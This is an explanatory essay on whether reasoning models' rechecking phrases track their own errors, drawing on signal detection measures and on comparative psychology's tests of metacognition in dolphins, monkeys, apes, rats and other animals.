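# Testing self-monitoring in reasoning models with methods from animal metacognition research

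## What would it mean for a recheck to track error?

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking, as when a student senses that an answer may be wrong and goes back over it. Comparative psychologists, who study animal minds, have spent decades testing for it in monkeys, apes and dolphins, none of which can describe what they are thinking. A similar problem has come up with reasoning models, AI systems that write out their working before they answer. The working often contains phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", which look like self-doubt. Methods from animal research offer a way to test whether these phrases appear where the model is likely to be wrong.

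Take an invented example. The problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, and the model writes:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100. There are 25 multiples of 5. Wait, 100 divided by 5 is 20, so there are 20 of them. Multiples of 15 are in both lists, and there are 6 of those. Let me recheck that: 6 × 15 = 90 and 7 × 15 = 105, so 6 is right. The total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

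The model reached the correct answer and wrote two rechecks along the way. A recheck is a passage in which a model writes that it will doubt, verify or revise its earlier reasoning. These two open with the recheck markers "wait" and "let me recheck". The "wait" comes right after the model wrote 25 instead of 20, and it corrects the error. The "let me recheck" follows a correct step and changes nothing. One trace isn't enough to tell whether this model's rechecks are related to its mistakes, because a routine of rechecking every other line would also have caught the 25.

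### What the training rewards

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers once improved these models mainly with larger training runs. More recently, they have also trained models to work on a problem for longer and to write out intermediate steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the results "reasoning systems" and the intermediate text a "chain of thought". Its example is a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and justified every line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in writing, compared them, and chose the coffee bean.

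Much of this ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The method suits problems whose answers a program can check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason the method is central to reasoning models. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in all major general-purpose models.

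The best-documented case is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a reward that depended on whether the final answer was correct, not on the content of the reasoning. The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that the model had to put maths answers in a box so that a program could compare them with known solutions, while its code was run against test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, was for keeping the reasoning between the right tags. For each question, the researchers sampled 16 responses and calculated an "advantage" for each by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's own reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then made responses with a positive advantage more likely.

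That advantage belongs to the whole response. Suppose the trace above had been one of the 16 and some of the others had been wrong. Training would have made its text more likely, the needless recheck along with the useful one. There is some indirect pressure the other way, because a recheck that catches a slip can turn a losing response into a winning one. But at no point does the reward score a recheck for coming at the right moment. (Nor does reinforcement learning have to be the origin of the markers, since a model may already have picked them up from earlier training text.)

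### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, set out the framework that most later work on metacognition uses. They split thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta-level, which holds a model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back, which starts, continues or stops something at the object level. For a reasoning model, monitoring means registering how likely its own answer or step is to be wrong. When control and monitoring work together, the model changes what it does next because of what it registered.

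Monitoring and control do not always work together. Nelson and Narens describe one mechanism that receives information but cannot act on it, and another that acts without feedback. Even when people have both, the two are only loosely matched. In one of Nelson's experiments, students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would remember it, but they later recalled 49% of the items.

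Language models provide examples of both kinds of separation. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for a confidence score before and after each of 100 problems. In most of the models, accuracy rose with confidence, but reasoning length had no such consistent relation to it. Anthropic's models often wrote less when confidence was high, several open-weight models wrote more, and in no model did low confidence consistently lead to extra reasoning. The scores were still useful. When an outside program used them to decide whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 should try again, the model's accuracy on 1,859 questions rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. Some of that gain came from having several attempts to choose from, since four attempts at every question plus a selection step reached 53.7%. The program did better with an average of 2.4 attempts.

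Budget forcing, a technique Cao and colleagues used as a comparison, is an example of action without monitoring. If a model finishes before it has used a set amount of reasoning, software adds a cue such as "Wait" and the model continues from there. The result reads like a recheck, but a token count triggered it. Budget forcing still raised accuracy to 51.5%, so a recheck that helps is weak evidence that monitoring prompted it.

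Behaviour can also leave it unclear whether a model lacks monitoring or control. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) let 20 models keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Five of them kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli reads this as consistent with monitoring without control, but a model with no monitoring would behave the same way.

*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human monitoring relies on processes at least partly distinct from those that produce the answer, whereas in a language model the same parameters produce both the answer and the critique. The critique therefore shares the answer's blind spots. I think this is an argument about how good a model's monitoring can get, so it is still reasonable to look for monitoring.

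It does not show that there is none. Nelson and Narens define their levels by the direction in which information flows and do not require separate machinery. The models that Cao and colleagues tested also generally gave their wrong answers lower scores than their right ones.

### Three accounts of why rechecks appear

On the monitoring account, an internal signal of likely error triggers rechecks. In the trace above, writing "25" would have produced internal activity associated with being wrong, and that activity would have led to the "wait". *ReasoningFlow* (2026) provides some evidence for this account from three reasoning models working on competition maths and graduate-level science questions. Steps that a model later commented on favourably were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% when the comment was uncertain and 45.6% when it was negative. However, nearly half of the steps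 that received a negative comment were correct, and the figures don't show what information the models based their comments on.

According to the cue account, a model rechecks in response to visible features that go with difficulty, such as a problem's type or length. For example, people often make mistakes on counting problems with overlapping lists, and a model could have learned to write "wait" more often in them. It would then recheck in roughly the right places without registering anything about its own step, and an outsider who read the same text could pick those places equally well.

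On the habit account, rechecks appear because training made them common at certain points, whatever the chance of error. A model might write "let me recheck" after any count, just as some people say "touch wood". *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar claim about small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which "generate text that looks like reflection" when told to critique their work. The critiques removed some calculation errors but introduced more false statements and leaps of logic, and the reasoning got slightly worse overall. Because these were small models responding to a request, the result does not carry over directly to rechecks that a reasoning model writes unprompted. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report the more general view that apparent metacognition in language models is a by-product of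 copying patterns in the training data. But a model that learned to recheck by copying could still do so when an error is likely, just as people who learn "hold on" from others can still say it at the right moment.

One model may fit different accounts on different tasks. In Cacioli's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones by 8.3 percentage points on a learning task and by 93 points on a task about comparing magnitudes. Twelve of the 20 models changed their pattern from one task to another. Each model saw each item only once, so some of the variation may be noise, and withdrawing an answer differs from rechecking a step. Still, these results are a good reason to be wary of judging a model on maths problems alone.

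### Hits, false alarms, d' and c

Testing whether rechecks track error requires comparing how often they follow wrong steps with how often they follow correct ones. Researchers sometimes infer monitoring from the number of rechecks alone. *Reflective Recovery* (2026), for example, reports that a newly trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times on a set of competition problems, against 60 for a baseline, and presents this as a sign that the model can actively monitor its reasoning. The count can't show that, because a model that wrote "I was wrong" after every line would score even higher.

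Signal detection theory is the standard tool for such comparisons. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, recommend it for any area of psychology in which someone has to tell two types of stimulus apart. McMaster University's *Signal Detection Theory Handout* explains it with a radiologist who looks for tumours on a scan. Seeing a tumour that is there is a hit, and seeing one that is not there is a false alarm. For rechecks, the hit rate is the share of wrong steps that the model rechecks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that it rechecks. Two measures follow:

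d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for one half, positive for larger proportions and negative for smaller ones. Sensitivity, d', measures how well rechecks separate errors from correct steps, and it is 0 when the model rechecks both at the same rate. The criterion, c, measures how readily the model rechecks steps, whether or not they are wrong. A lower value means it rechecks more readily.

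The formulas assume that each step produces some amount of evidence of error, that wrong steps produce more on average, and that a recheck follows when the amount passes a threshold. If the amounts for wrong and correct steps form two bell curves of equal width, d' is the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, and c is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, applied these measures to recheck markers. They gave models partial solutions, some correct and some with one planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether a marker appeared within the next two sentences. The test detects only marker words, so it misses any rechecking that a model does without them.

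Suppose a model writes 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong. It rechecks 60 of the wrong steps and 270 of the 900 correct ones. The hit rate is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate 0.30, with z values of about 0.25 and −0.52, so d' is about 0.78 and c about 0.14. This model's rechecks track error, even though most of them, 270 out of 330, follow correct steps. The chance that a step is wrong is 10% overall, but 18% if the model rechecks it and 6% if it doesn't.

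A model that rechecked more often could have the same sensitivity. If it rechecked 84 of the wrong steps and 527 of the correct ones, d' would still be 0.78, c would fall to about −0.61, and knowing that a step was rechecked would raise the chance that it was wrong only to 14%. That chance also depends on the error rate. If half of all steps were wrong and the hit and false-alarm rates kept their original values, a rechecked step would have a 67% chance of being wrong, with d' and c unchanged.

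Confidence ratings need a similar distinction. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, separate sensitivity, which is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, from calibration, which is whether confidence matches the actual rate of success. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had good sensitivity but poor calibration in the tests by Cao and colleagues. After solving the problems, it gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 87% of the time, but its scores differed from its actual accuracy by about 41 percentage points on average.

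A positive d' does not by itself favour the monitoring account. The 60 and the 270 could also come from a model that responds only to how hard a problem looks. Suppose it rechecks 70% of steps in hard-looking problems and 20% in easy-looking ones, with no regard to whether the step is wrong:

| Problems | Wrong steps | Rechecked | Correct steps | Rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-looking | 80 | 56 | 180 | 126 |
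| Easy-looking | 20 | 4 | 720 | 144 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 900 | 270 |

Over all the problems, d' is 0.78, as before, but it is 0 among the hard-looking problems and 0 among the easy-looking ones. The rechecks track error only because the model makes more errors on hard-looking problems and also rechecks more there. A habit that happened to be stronger at error-prone points would also produce a positive d' over all the problems.

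Tracking error in this sense also doesn't require consciousness. A spell-checker has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and therefore a d', but nobody supposes that it feels unsure about a word. Animal researchers likewise study confidence without verbal reports. Steyvers and Peters mention rats that wait longer for a food reward after some decisions than after others, which researchers read as a sign of confidence. Nelson and Narens were cautious even about people's introspective reports, and treated them as data to explain, much as someone who studies telescopes examines the distortions along with the valid image. One can treat a model's "wait, is that right?" the same way and count how often it follows a wrong step, without first deciding whether there is any feeling of doubt behind it.

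## How do psychologists test whether an animal knows it is unsure?

An animal can't say that it is unsure, so psychologists give it other ways to respond to uncertainty, such as skipping a question, placing a small bet instead of a large one, or looking for more information before it chooses. Each option helps an animal that doesn't know the answer but leaves one that does know worse off. The researchers count how often the animal uses these options in each situation.

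### Skipping a hard trial

This line of research began with a dolphin. *Animal Metacognition* (Smith, Beran and colleagues, 2009) reviews the experiment, which J. David Smith and another team published in 1995. The dolphin heard a repeating tone and chose a paddle. The "high" paddle was correct for a tone of 2,100 Hz, and the "low" paddle for any tone from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A correct choice earned food, while a wrong one led to a timeout. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* (Eaton, Billette and Vonk, 2020), a third paddle gave no food itself but replaced the trial with an easy one, in which the dolphin always identified a low tone correctly and earned food.

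Researchers call such an option an uncertainty response. The dolphin did well with tones far below 2,100 Hz, but closer to that pitch he made more mistakes, and at one point he did no better than chance. He used the third paddle most in this region, especially for tones only 14 Hz (about an eighth of a semitone) below 2,100 Hz. He also slowed down and wavered on these trials. If he had pressed the third paddle at random, he would have used it about equally at every pitch.

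However, tones close to 2,100 Hz had mostly led to timeouts for the dolphin, so he may simply have learned to avoid them. In 1997, Shields, Smith and Washburn gave rhesus monkeys a task in which no single sight or sound was associated with failure. The monkey saw two rectangles filled with lit pixels and used a joystick to report whether they were equally dense. It could also move the cursor to a star to skip the trial after a short wait, which grew longer if the monkey overused the star. The researchers mixed sparse pairs with dense ones, so the monkey had to compare the two rectangles rather than rely on the density of either one. They also kept the task hard by adjusting the difference in density to the monkey's recent performance.

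The two monkeys chose the star to skip a trial most often when "same" and "different" were hardest to tell apart. Six people who did the same task produced almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two species. This close match in behaviour doesn't establish that monkeys and people skipped trials for the same reason, because either species could have relied on how similar the rectangles looked.

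### Choosing before the test appears

The dolphin and the monkeys decided whether to skip while the difficult tone or picture was in front of them. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton had rhesus monkeys decide earlier, when all they had to go on was memory. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, writes that the field came to treat this design as its gold standard. A trial runs as follows:

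1. The monkey sees a clip-art image, the sample, on a touchscreen.
2. The image disappears and there is a delay.
3. Two symbols appear. Touching one starts a memory test, and touching the other declines it. On some trials only the symbol for taking the test appears.
4. If the monkey takes the test, it has to pick out the sample from a set of images. A correct choice earns a food it likes, and a wrong one earns nothing. If the monkey declines, it gets a less attractive food for certain.

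A trial is forced if the monkey can't decline the test, and chosen if it could have declined but took the test anyway. The design needs both because researchers can't see whether the monkey would have answered correctly on a test it declines. Forced trials provide those missing answers, since they include the tests the monkey would have skipped if it could.

For example, suppose the test has four images and the monkey remembers the sample on 60 of 100 trials. On the other 40 it guesses and gets a quarter right, so its accuracy on forced trials is 70%. If it declined tests at random, its accuracy on chosen trials would also be 70%. But if it declines 30 of the 40 tests for which it has forgotten the sample, and none of the others, it takes 70 tests and gets 62.5 right on average, an accuracy of 89%.

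If a longer delay means that the monkey remembers the sample on only 20 trials out of 100, its forced accuracy falls to 40%. If it still declines three quarters of the tests for which it has forgotten the sample, it skips 60 of the 100, and its accuracy on the rest is 62.5%. It declines twice as often as before, and the gap between chosen and forced accuracy has grown from about 19 points to 22.5.

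Psychologists use two standard criteria for metacognition in animals. An animal should decline more tests as they get harder, and it should be more accurate on tests it chooses to take than on tests it is forced to take, especially when the tests are hard. One of Hampton's monkeys met both criteria. After long delays, it declined more tests, and its accuracy fell much less on chosen tests than on forced ones.

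The monkey's higher accuracy on chosen trials than on forced trials with the same delay is more informative than its tendency to decline after long delays. It could have learned to decline based on the length of the delay, without consulting its memory, but that can't explain the difference in accuracy. Nor could the monkey go by the images, because, as Smith and colleagues point out, Hampton reused a limited set in random order and no image went with any particular response. The monkey must have relied on something that varied from one trial to the next. The strength of its memory is the obvious candidate, though it could also have relied on whether it had been looking at the screen when the sample appeared.

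Hampton also ran probe trials without a sample. The monkey waited through the usual delay, then chose whether to take a test on an image it had never seen. The monkeys declined these tests more often than normal ones. A rule based only on delay would not produce that result, but the monkeys could easily see that the sample was missing, so this test does not isolate memory either.

Foote and Crystal adapted the design for rats in 2007. A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long by pressing one of two levers. Before the levers appeared, it could poke its nose into one opening to take the test or into another to decline. A correct answer earned 6 pellets, a wrong answer none, and declining earned 3. The rats declined more often when the noise was near the middle of the range and so harder to classify. Their accuracy also fell more steeply on forced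 trials than on chosen ones, so they too met both criteria.

The payoffs in the rat study make the result a little odd. A rat that guesses is right half the time, so it earns 3 pellets on average, the same as it gets for declining. Declining therefore made the reward certain but gave the rats hardly any extra food. Crystal has since come to doubt his own finding, because simple models with no self-monitoring can meet both criteria.

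### Betting on an answer

An animal that skips a trial leaves no answer to score. In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (*Psychological Science*, 2007), Kornell, Son and Terrace avoided this by having rhesus monkeys answer first and bet afterwards. In the memory version of the task, a monkey saw six pictures one after another. It then saw nine pictures together and had to touch the one that had been among the six. Before finding out whether it was right, the monkey chose between two icons. The high-risk icon added three tokens to the monkey's bank if the answer was right and took three away if it was wrong. The low-risk icon added one token either way. The monkey could exchange its tokens for food.

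If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, a high-risk bet earns on average

3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3

tokens. That is more than the single certain token only when *p* is above two thirds. A monkey that has picked one of the nine pictures at random has a one in nine chance of being right, and would lose 2.3 tokens on an average high-risk bet. So a monkey that can tell a guess from a memory has a good reason to bet differently on them. The monkeys did choose the high-risk icon more often after correct answers than after wrong ones.

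Every trial produces both an answer and a bet, so researchers can count hits and false alarms without forced trials. A low-risk bet after a wrong answer is a hit, and one after a correct answer is a false alarm.

The monkeys had learned to bet before they did the memory task. According to Ferrigno et al. (2019), an animal in such training usually masters a simple task first, such as touching the longest of several lines, and only then sees the betting screen. Kornell and colleagues found that monkeys with this kind of experience immediately carried their betting over to a new perceptual task and to the memory task. That is hard to explain if they had only learned to bet low when two lines looked alike, since the memory task had no lines. They must have been using something that the tasks share, which could be a sense of confidence or something that goes with it, such as a slow response.

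In their second experiment, Kornell and colleagues let the monkeys request hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. The monkeys learned to request hints when they needed the information. In Nelson and Narens's terms, asking for a hint is control because it changes how the monkey deals with the problem, which a bet placed after the answer cannot do.

*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) lists four requirements for evidence of metacognition that Hampton proposed and researchers generally accept. The animal must do something that researchers can score for accuracy, and its performance must vary. It must also regulate that behavior with a second one, such as skipping a trial or studying for longer, and this must improve its performance. Hint requests can meet all four requirements. Bets can earn a monkey more food but don't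 change its answers, so they are better evidence of monitoring than of control.

Other researchers have varied the timing and form of the bet. Subias and colleagues report that Morgan and colleagues let rhesus monkeys bet before or after a memory test, and that in both cases the monkeys generally bet high on the trials they got right. Beran and colleagues tested chimpanzees without icons, using a kind of bet that an ape needs little training to understand. After answering on a computer, a chimpanzee had to walk to another spot to collect its food, and it lost the food if it didn't get there in time. It received no feedback before it had to set off. The chimpanzees made the trip more often after correct answers than after wrong ones.

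### Looking before choosing

In 2001, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter developed a test that requires even less of the animal. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view of the ape and sometimes behind a screen. The ape may choose only one tube, and it keeps the food if it chooses correctly. Before choosing, it can bend down and look through the tubes. It has reason to look only if it didn't see where the food went.

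Chimpanzees and orangutans looked more often when they had not seen the hiding. Eaton and colleagues point out several advantages of this design. It takes little training, so the animal has less time to learn which cues go with a reward, and all the tubes look the same. The experimenter also knows what the animal has had a chance to learn. In the dolphin's task, by contrast, researchers could only infer from the pitch of the tone how likely he was to be confused.

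Of the four designs, this one is most like a reasoning model's rechecking. The ape could choose immediately but makes the effort to check first, much as a model that writes "let me recheck" spends extra tokens before it answers. Researchers can therefore score looks the same way as rechecks, counting a look after a hidden baiting as a hit and a look after a visible one as a false alarm.

The comparison is limited because an ape that looks into a tube gets new information, while a model that rechecks a sum usually has only the text it has already written and whatever it can work out from that. Rechecking is therefore closer to going over one's memory than to looking in the tube. The ape also never saw where the food went, whereas a model that made a slip had everything it needed to get the sum right.

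Call and Carpenter's apes also produced false alarms. Subias and colleagues report that three of the six chimpanzees looked excessively, and that one of the three orangutans searched when it didn't need to. In later experiments, animals that had seen the food being hidden almost always looked first in the tube that held it, so they evidently remembered where the food was and looked anyway.

Call suggested that apes that looked unnecessarily were being careful, much as travellers check for a passport they know is in their bag. He called this the passport effect. It should be strongest when the stakes are high and checking is easy, and the evidence fits. Apes made more unnecessary looks when the food was more attractive. When looking took more effort, they made fewer unnecessary looks but still looked when they needed to. Some apes could also locate food by its rattle when the experimenter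 shook the tube, and they looked less after hearing it.

Another possible explanation is that animals enjoy looking at food. Subias and colleagues tested this on Japanese macaques with a single tube that held food the monkeys couldn't reach right away. The monkeys had almost nothing to be unsure about, but they still looked, especially when the food was a favourite. However, they looked more often when there were four tubes, and the monkeys that made the most unnecessary looks with four tubes looked least at the single one. Pleasure therefore probably explains some of the looking, but not all of it.

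Two other experiments used versions of the task that are useful for comparison with language models. Beran, Smith and Perdue (2013), in *Language-Trained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Name What They Have Seen*, worked with three chimpanzees that had learned to name foods. To get a food from a container, a chimpanzee had to name it, and it could either do so immediately or check the container first. The chimpanzees were more likely to check when they could not have known what was inside. They checked before answering in symbols, which is also the form a language model's answers take.

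Rosati and Santos (2016), in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, minimized the role of training by giving each of 120 monkeys a single trial, which left no time to learn a habit during the experiment. Two tubes lay on the ground in a V shape, and a monkey could look into both from the point where they met. Monkeys that had seen the food go in tended to go to where it was, while those whose view had been blocked tended to go to the meeting point and look. Subias and colleagues don't regard this result as strong evidence of metacognition on its own, because a monkey with no preference for either tube might drift towards the middle for other reasons.

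### Which species pass

Subias and colleagues rated the evidence for each primate species that researchers had tested by 2024:

| Evidence | Species |
|---|---|
| High | Chimpanzees, orangutans, gorillas, rhesus macaques |
| Moderate | Bonobos, lion-tailed macaques, Japanese macaques, Guinea baboons, tufted capuchins |
| Low | Red-bellied, ring-tailed, and black and white ruffed lemurs |

A high rating means that a species succeeded in more than one type of test with suitable controls. A moderate rating can mean either that results were mixed or that researchers have used only one type of test, as with bonobos. The ratings in the table therefore partly reflect how much each species has been studied. The lemurs' low rating is based on one study with tubes, in which the animals may not have understood that some of the tubes were transparent.

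Some of the results behind the high ratings are weak. Orangutans and gorillas could decline a memory test by taking one guaranteed grape instead of searching for two, and they tended to decline when they lacked information. But when they had to decide before the test, as Hampton's monkeys did, only one orangutan and one gorilla declined appropriately. Some individuals in such experiments never decline, and Smith has observed the same in people.

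Capuchins are the most puzzling case. They rarely used an uncertainty response in a pixel-density task, even when errors were penalized, although they used it somewhat more after the rewards were changed. In tests with tubes, some looked into transparent tubes and into bent ones that could never show them the food. When looking took more effort, capuchins looked less whether or not they knew where the food was, while apes and macaques mainly gave up unnecessary looks. Yet capuchins did show some confidence in their correct answers when they had to move to another place for the reward. Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, call capuchins' searching "selective but not strategic" because they found that the monkeys searched to fill gaps in their knowledge but did not adapt the search to what they needed to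 know.

Evidence is thinner outside the primates. Besides the dolphin and the rats, Eaton and colleagues mention western scrub jays and pigeons. The jays looked into tubes more often when they were likely to be uncertain about the food, but the pigeons showed no sign of metacognition in memory tests. Eaton and colleagues themselves tested an Arctic fox called Burton, who looked no more often when he had not seen the food go in than when he had. Burton was one animal, aged about 13, so his result is weak evidence about foxes in general.

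Studies of dogs show how much results can depend on the set-up. In one study, ten dogs could check two boxes through a window before pressing a lever, but they rarely did, whether or not they had seen where the food was. In a later study with more dogs, the dogs could look through a gap in a fence and walk around it to the food, and they looked more often when they had not seen the food being hidden. A dog that fails the first test may be able to monitor what it knows but not have worked out what the window is for.

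Subias and colleagues conclude that researchers now agree great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their thinking. Crystal objects that declaring a consensus won't settle the question as long as models without metacognition can reproduce the main results.

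## How can learned cues produce the same behaviour?

The models Crystal has in mind learn from reward. In most experiments with an uncertainty response, an animal works through a long series of trials, and food or a timeout follows many of its choices. It has many chances to learn when skipping a trial is the better choice, and it doesn't need to consult its own state of mind to do so, just as a driver doesn't when learning to avoid a certain road on Friday afternoons.

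### Public cues and private signals

In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, Hampton (2009) sorts the possible explanations by whether the animal uses private signals or public cues. Private signals are available only from the animal's own internal state, while an outside observer could use public cues just as well.

Hampton illustrates the difference with two questions. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to try to recall it, and nobody else can do that for you. If you are a psychologist and a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you will say yes because of your training and what you know about six-year-olds. Your friend could have predicted your success about as well as you did. Hampton counts both judgements as metacognition in a broad sense, but only the one about the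 book depends on a private signal.

An animal could use public cues in the stimulus. The dolphin, for example, may have learned to avoid tones near 2,100 Hz. Hampton suggests testing this by moving the animal to a new range, with 3,100 Hz as the high tone and 2,200 to 3,099 Hz as the low ones. If it had learned to avoid particular pitches, it would have to learn which new ones to avoid, but if it was responding to doubt, it should immediately skip the tones just below 3,100 Hz. Cues can also come from outside the task. A monkey that does badly whenever a noise or an itch distracts it could learn to decline trials after noises and itches.

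The animal's own behaviour can also be a cue. Animals are often slower on trials they get wrong, and monkeys look back and forth between the options. Hampton warns against taking this as evidence that the animal knows it is unsure, because an animal with no ready response will be slow whether or not it knows. But if slowness goes with errors, the animal can learn to skip or bet low when it has been slow. Kornell and colleagues' monkeys were slower both when they were wrong and when they bet low, so they may have relied on this cue in the memory task too.

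Hampton treats such behaviour as public because anyone with a stopwatch could measure it. But the line between public and private is slightly blurred. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out that an animal feels its own movements when it wavers, while others can only see them.

Response competition requires no learning about difficulty. In many experiments the animal sees the possible answers and the uncertainty response together and can make only one choice. If it knows the answer, it has a strong tendency to give that answer, but if it doesn't, its tendency to give either answer is weak and it chooses the uncertainty response by default. The same could happen in the tests with tubes. An ape that saw where the food went heads straight for it, while one that didn't see isn't drawn to any particular tube and is more likely to do something else, such as bend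 down and look. Researchers can prevent this competition by offering the uncertainty response before or after the test.

The dolphin's behaviour fits all of these explanations as well as a private sense of doubt. Hampton thinks researchers can probably infer private signals in animals only by ruling out the public explanations, and he doubts that his list of these explanations is complete.

### A learner that passes without monitoring

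Cues in the stimulus are enough to meet the two standard criteria, which are that an animal declines more of the hard tests and is more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones. Imagine a learner that sees three stimuli equally often. A correct answer earns 1 point and an error costs 1, so if it is right with probability *p*, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average. Declining always earns 0.2. The learner stores the average payoff for each stimulus and picks the better option:

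| Stimulus | Accuracy | Average payoff for answering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.8 | Answer |
| Medium | 75% | 0.5 | Answer |
| Hard | 55% | 0.1 | Decline |

Its accuracy on forced trials is 73.3%, the average over all three stimuli. On chosen trials it answers only the easy and medium stimuli, and its accuracy is 82.5%. It meets both criteria using three stored numbers, which anyone could calculate from the score sheet.

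The advantage comes entirely from mixing stimuli of different difficulty. The learner is right 90% of the time on the easy stimulus and 75% of the time on the medium one, whether or not it could have declined. It never chooses to answer the hard one. A researcher who compared chosen and forced trials within each level of difficulty would therefore find no advantage.

Noise in perception can bring the advantage back. The same tone may sound slightly higher on one trial than on the next. Suppose a learner has to classify tones as high or low, and its impressions of any one tone form a bell curve. It answers according to which side of the boundary the impression falls. It has also learned that answers pay poorly when the impression is within half a standard deviation of the boundary, so it declines those trials. The results for three tones are:

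| Distance of tone from boundary (standard deviations) | Declined | Correct, forced trials | Correct, chosen trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 24% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 69.1% | 75.9% |

The learner is now more accurate on chosen trials for every tone, by 1.6 points for the easiest and about 7 points for the other two. It declines the hardest tone when that tone happens to sound close to the boundary, and it would be right on only 56% of those trials if forced to answer.

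An observer who knows which tone was played can't tell which of these trials the learner will decline, because that depends on an impression only the learner has. By Hampton's definition, then, the learner uses a private signal. But it has learned only that borderline tones bring little reward, and it has no information about how well it judges tones. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, describe this difference by separating primary representations, which are about a stimulus, from secondary ones, which are about a primary representation. They accept only secondary representations as metacognition, and they argue that the results of existing experiments can be explained without them.

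### Models that learn from reward

Smith, who had led the dolphin study, also helped to make the case against the standard criteria. In *The comparative study of metacognition* (2008), he and his colleagues Beran, Couchman and Coutinho modelled an animal that cannot monitor itself. It chooses as follows:

1. Each answer has a strength, which is greatest for the clearest examples and falls off exponentially as stimuli become less like them. Near the boundary, both answers are weak.
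2. The uncertainty response has the same low strength for every stimulus, because the animal has earned rewards for it whatever the stimulus was.
3. The stimulus produces a noisy impression, and the animal makes whichever response is strongest for that impression.

On a graph, the strengths of the two answers are curves that fall towards the middle, and the strength of the uncertainty response is a flat line. The simulated animal declined trials where the line was above both curves. It declined difficult trials most often, and the advantage of chosen over forced trials appeared as the task got harder. The paper concludes that rewarding the uncertainty response directly is risky, and that comparing chosen and forced trials doesn't remove the problem.

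This model expresses response competition mathematically. It is harder to rule out than the learner with three stored payoffs because it doesn't depend on learning anything about the hard stimuli. If researchers moved the boundary and the animal learned the new answers, the same flat line would be highest around the new boundary.

A language model could write "wait" and recheck its work for a similar reason. It chooses each word according to the scores it gives the possible next words. If training had given "wait" the same modest score at the start of every sentence, the model would choose it most often where no other word scored highly.

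Crystal and Foote accepted that the model explains their own results with rats, and extended it to Hampton's monkey by replacing the stimulus with a fading memory trace. In this version, the trace is weak after a long delay, so the monkey gives the uncertainty response. On trials without a sample, the most recent trace would come from the previous trial and would be even weaker. The monkey could therefore decline using the same trace it uses to pick out the image, without a second representation of how good its memory is.

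That explanation isn't public, however, since nobody else can observe the monkey's memory trace. Smith and colleagues argue that a monkey that declines because its memory is dim is monitoring its memory "in a limited sense". The two sides largely agree about what information the monkey uses but disagree about whether using it is enough for metacognition.

Some researchers tried to challenge the model with experiments that didn't reward the uncertainty response. In 2006, Beran and colleagues had two rhesus monkeys judge whether a screen showed more or fewer dots than a centre value that they never saw. Moving the cursor to a question mark skipped the trial but earned no food, hint or easy trial. The monkeys still chose the question mark most often for the numbers closest to the centre.

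Crystal and Foote replied that some reward for skipping remained. The monkeys had earned food for the same downward joystick movement in earlier experiments. Errors also led to a 20-second timeout, so skipping could save time. Suppose a trial takes 3 seconds and a monkey gets 90% of its other trials right. With timeouts included, it earns 0.9 pellets every 5 seconds on those trials. A trial on which it can only guess takes 13 seconds on average and earns half a pellet. If the monkey skips that trial after 3 seconds, it can earn 1.8 pellets in the 10 seconds it has saved.

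The time saved by skipping hard trials could keep an animal skipping them without any monitoring. Smith and colleagues objected that skipping saves time only if the animal already picks out the hard trials, which they took to require metacognition. An animal that skipped everything would never eat. But in the flat-line model, the animal picks out the hard trials simply because its answers are weak there. It only has to learn from the food how high the line should be, and Crystal and Foote's simulation showed that an intermediate height earned the most food per minute.

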